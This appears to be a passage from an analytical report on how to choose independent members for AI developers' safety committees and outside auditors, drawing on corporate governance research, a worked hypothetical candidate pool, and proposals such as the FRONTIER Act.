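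Rodrigues (2008) argues in *The Fetishization of Independence* that a lack of ties is useful only where there is a conflict of interest, and that the definition of independence should fit that conflict. When directors set an executive's pay, for example, their financial ties to that executive matter, but the rules mostly cover ties to the company. Where there is no conflict, she sees no reason to expect a part-time outsider to serve shareholders better than an insider.

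On a safety committee, the main conflict is between what people gain from releasing a model and the risk to everybody else. The exchanges' list doesn't fit this conflict well. For example, it allows large shareholdings, but a committee member who owned many shares could lose money by delaying a profitable model. A list for safety committees would therefore need to cover shares in the developer, and also shares in competitors, whose owners might gain from a delay. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that because many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

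No list can cover every tie, and the exchanges leave the rest to the board's judgment. Nili (2017), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, found that companies usually tell investors little about how the board reached its decision, and that neither the exchanges nor the Securities and Exchange Commission actively checks that decision. In June 2016 Nike made Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, its lead independent director. That September the two companies announced a watch they had developed together, without mentioning Cook's position at Nike. Shareholders had little means of judging whether the partnership affected his independence. Outsiders have the same difficulty with the OpenAI directors who run companies that are OpenAI customers.

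Hill and Nili argue that judging independence by a list of ties excludes some good monitors and admits some poor ones. Charles Elson joined the board of Sunbeam, an appliance maker, at the request of his friend Al Dunlap, the chief executive. He later helped remove Dunlap, who could not answer some troubling allegations. A strict test of friendship would have kept Elson off the board. Stephen Sanger, by contrast, was the lead independent director of the bank Wells Fargo, whose staff opened about 1.5 million accounts without customers' consent. A regulator found that, since 2005, the board had received reports of complaints about sales practices. The Federal Reserve later told Sanger that he did not appear to have led the independent directors in pressing management for more information and action.

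Hill and Nili's deeper objection is that the usual tests assume the danger is executives who enrich themselves at the company's expense. At Wells Fargo and Boeing, executives may instead have believed that they were helping the company grow or keep its market share. Hill and Nili see little reason to expect directors without ties to be more alert to this second danger. The objection applies strongly to AI developers, whose executives may sincerely believe that a fast release is good for the company and the world. A director who shares that belief can pass any test of ties. However, Hill and Nili admit that independent thinking is hard to define, which makes it easy for a company to claim that its directors have it.

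### A hypothetical pool of 100 candidates

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people are willing to serve on a developer's safety committee. Thirty are experts on AI safety, and 70 are experienced generalists, such as former judges and executives. Some would object to a dangerous release and the others would defer to management, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would object.

| Ties to the developer or its chief executive | Experts who would object | Experts who would defer | Generalists who would object | Generalists who would defer |
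|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden tie, such as shares or recent employment | 6 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Only a social or professional tie | 5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| No tie | 3 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

In both groups, people with weaker ties are more likely to object. But the experts work in a small field where most people know each other, so only four of the 30 have no tie. A bright-line test excludes everyone in the first row, and a stricter screen also excludes everyone in the second.

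| | No screen | Bright-line test | Stricter screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates who pass | 100 | 74 | 40 |
| People who pass but would defer | 58 | 40 | 19 |
| People excluded who would have objected | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Share of passing candidates who would object | 42% | 46% | 53% |
| Experts left who would object | 14 | 8 | 3 |

The bright-line test passes 40 people who would defer and excludes eight who would not, six of them experts. The stricter screen passes fewer than 20 who would defer but excludes 21 who would not. Each screen makes the average member more willing to object, but makes the committee less likely to include an expert who would. If the developer picked five members at random from those who passed, the chance of getting at least one such expert would be 54% with no screen, 45% with the bright-line test and 34% with the stricter screen.

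This result depends on how many of the excluded people are experts who would object. Such experts make up 14% of the pool but 23% of those the bright-line test excludes (6 of 26). If they had been only 3 of the 26, or 12%, the test would have slightly raised their share of the remaining candidates. Nobody has measured this share for AI safety, but the number of experts with forbidden ties is probably large. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that develop it, and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. Stricter tests can sharply reduce the number of people who qualify even where candidates are plentiful. When Hwang and Kim stopped counting socially tied directors as independent, the share of large US companies with a majority of independent directors fell from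 87% to 62%.

Applying different screens to different jobs could reduce the problem. Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor of an AI company should hold no direct stake in it, while other people on the audit should disclose any shares they have. If a long waiting period would exclude too many former employees, those still within it could work on a narrow technical question without leading the audit. A safety committee could likewise give votes only to people without ties to the company and take advice from experts who have them. The risk is that voting members who are generalists would follow their advisers, many of whom might defer to management. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work.

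### Serving shareholders and protecting other people

Most studies of independent directors measure how well they serve shareholders, but a safety committee may have to act against shareholders' interests. Suppose a release would earn shareholders $2 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, of which the company could pay only $50 billion. The expected cost to shareholders is $0.5 billion, so they gain $1.5 billion on average, and a director who monitored perfectly for them would approve the release. But the expected harm to everyone is $5 billion, so the release does $3 billion more harm than good on average.

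A finding that certain directors raise profits or share prices therefore can't show that they would be good at overseeing safety. Other outcomes are more relevant, but the two studies of workplace injuries contradict each other. Hill and Nili cite research that links independent directors to lower company risk and greater willingness to adopt social responsibility programs. But adopting such a program is much easier than blocking a profitable product.

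The findings about why directors keep quiet should carry over better to AI safety committees. Friendship with the chief executive, or fear of losing their seat, can make it hard for members to refuse a request, whether the refusal would protect shareholders or the public.

Vetoing a release also differs from dismissing a chief executive, the decision for which the evidence in favor of independent directors is strongest. Boards usually dismiss chief executives after visibly bad results. A safety committee has to act before any harm occurs, using technical evidence that comes mostly from the developer. In some ways a veto is easier, since nobody has to find a new chief executive and the staff are less likely to threaten to resign. But committee members must then keep working with the executives they refused, perhaps through several more releases. They may never learn whether they were right,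 because nobody sees what the model would have done after release. The Israeli minutes and Chinese voting records are closer to this situation than the dismissal studies, and they show that directors seldom reject a proposal.

Gordon's argument for independent directors also applies less well to safety. He argues that outsiders became better monitors as share prices came to reflect more information about companies, because directors could judge performance without relying on insiders. He writes that "uninformed independence has limited value", and thinks a private company that discloses nothing might do better with mostly insiders, even for monitoring. A share price can reflect what investors expect a model to earn, but it is a poor guide to whether the model is safe. If Gordon is right, a safety committee needs a source of safety information that management does not control.

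### Other ways to choose members

The best-supported alternative is to have someone other than management appoint the members. The studies of nominating and audit committees both suggest that directors monitor better when the chief executive has no part in choosing them. Gordon adds that chief executives came to accept independent nominating committees but fought "tooth and nail" against letting shareholders nominate directors themselves. They presumably expected shareholder nominations to constrain them more.

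Hill and Nili favor directors nominated by shareholders, but warn that hedge funds' nominees may care more about quick profits than about safety. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, Bebchuk and Hamdani propose giving public investors a strong say in electing or keeping some directors at companies with a controlling shareholder. These directors would have a special role only in decisions where the controlling shareholder's interests conflict with those of public investors. A safety committee could have a similarly limited role, but instead of investors, a body with a duty to people outside the company, such as a trust or a public authority, would have to choose its members. That body would also have to exclude management. OpenAI's foundation doesn't meet this condition, since Altman is one of its directors. Outside appointment also doesn't guarantee that members will be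 assertive. The Israeli directors rarely rejected a proposal even though government ministers had chosen them.

Research on pay and on share prices after directors' deaths gives some support for choosing members who joined before the chief executive took office. But a company whose founder has always been in charge has no such members. At other companies, they become fewer and longer-serving each year the chief executive stays, and Nili argues in a separate article that regulators have overlooked how long service might affect independence. A single long term without reappointment may be more practical, though the evidence for it, from Chinese directors' final terms, is indirect.

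A case-by-case review could accept someone like Elson and reject a friend who co-owns an airplane with the chief executive. It could also distinguish loyalty to the chief executive from wide connections in the industry, which matters because unusually well-connected directors may be better monitors, as Fogel and colleagues suggest. However, the case for such reviews rests mostly on legal argument and a few court cases, and there is no good comparison between directors chosen this way and directors chosen by a list. If the board reviewed its own members, outsiders would again have to trust its judgment, so Nili proposes that somebody independent verify its decisions.

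Nili mainly proposes fuller disclosure. A company would publish everything the board considered when it decided that a director was independent, and investors could then judge for themselves how much a tie mattered. This helps only if the people who read the disclosure can act on it, and OpenAI's foundation has no shareholders who could vote a director out. Disclosure could also make matters worse, as in the experiment where directors who had disclosed a friendship did more to help the chief executive. A safety committee member should at least tell someone with the power to remove them about any ties they have.

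### Access to staff and test results

Even members who are willing to object need to know when they should. Adding outside directors seems to have helped companies only where outsiders could easily get information. Hill and Nili suggest giving boards an office with its own staff to collect and analyze information independently of management. They also suggest that directors take turns as a "contrarian" who looks for reasons to reject management's proposals. Both ideas are plausible, but little direct evidence supports them.

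There is somewhat more evidence on internal auditors, who are employees but report to the board. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, examined a common arrangement in which one group of managers takes and manages risks, a second group advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check both. He found no high-quality studies of whether the whole arrangement reduces risk, but some studies suggest that internal audit alone helps. In a survey covering 37 German multinationals, managers of audited units reported a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, though this measures only what managers believed. Schuett also notes a criticism that the second group may not realize it sees only what the first chooses to show it, a mistake that a safety committee could easily make too.

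*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers combine board oversight with an audit function that is protected from peer pressure and can challenge decisions. Brundage and colleagues describe in more detail what outside auditors might need to see, including incident reports, internal risk assessments, records of decisions and versions of a model without its safety guardrails. Auditors should also be able to interview staff, and should judge a company less favorably if it refuses access without a good reason. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one based mainly on direct evidence $1 million or more. The largest developers could easily afford this, and a committee that could order such an audit itself would depend much less on management.

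### Proposals for independent oversight of AI

Many developers have no board committee to appoint members to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the published safety policies of 12 developers and found board-level oversight of risk in only three. Most of the policies left the chief executive substantial discretion over whether to proceed.

Recent proposals address the independence of outside assessors more than that of board members. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US Congress with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July version, which Trahan has since revised. Under that version, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization, which could see unredacted records at any time. If the organization concluded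 that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Commerce Department would set standards for verifiers' technical qualifications and their independence from the developers they assess, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. A government watchdog would also report annually on verifiers' independence from the AI industry. The summary includes no rules on who may sit on a developer's safety committee.

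Developers would still hire their own verifiers, and Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. Other industries often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. Auditors would struggle to meet that limit in such a small industry, since one that worked equally for five AI developers and nobody else would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they check.

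The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry, given that there are only about five leading developers. Government assessors would not depend on developers' fees, but they would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. They would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts, many of whom own shares in the companies or used to work for them.
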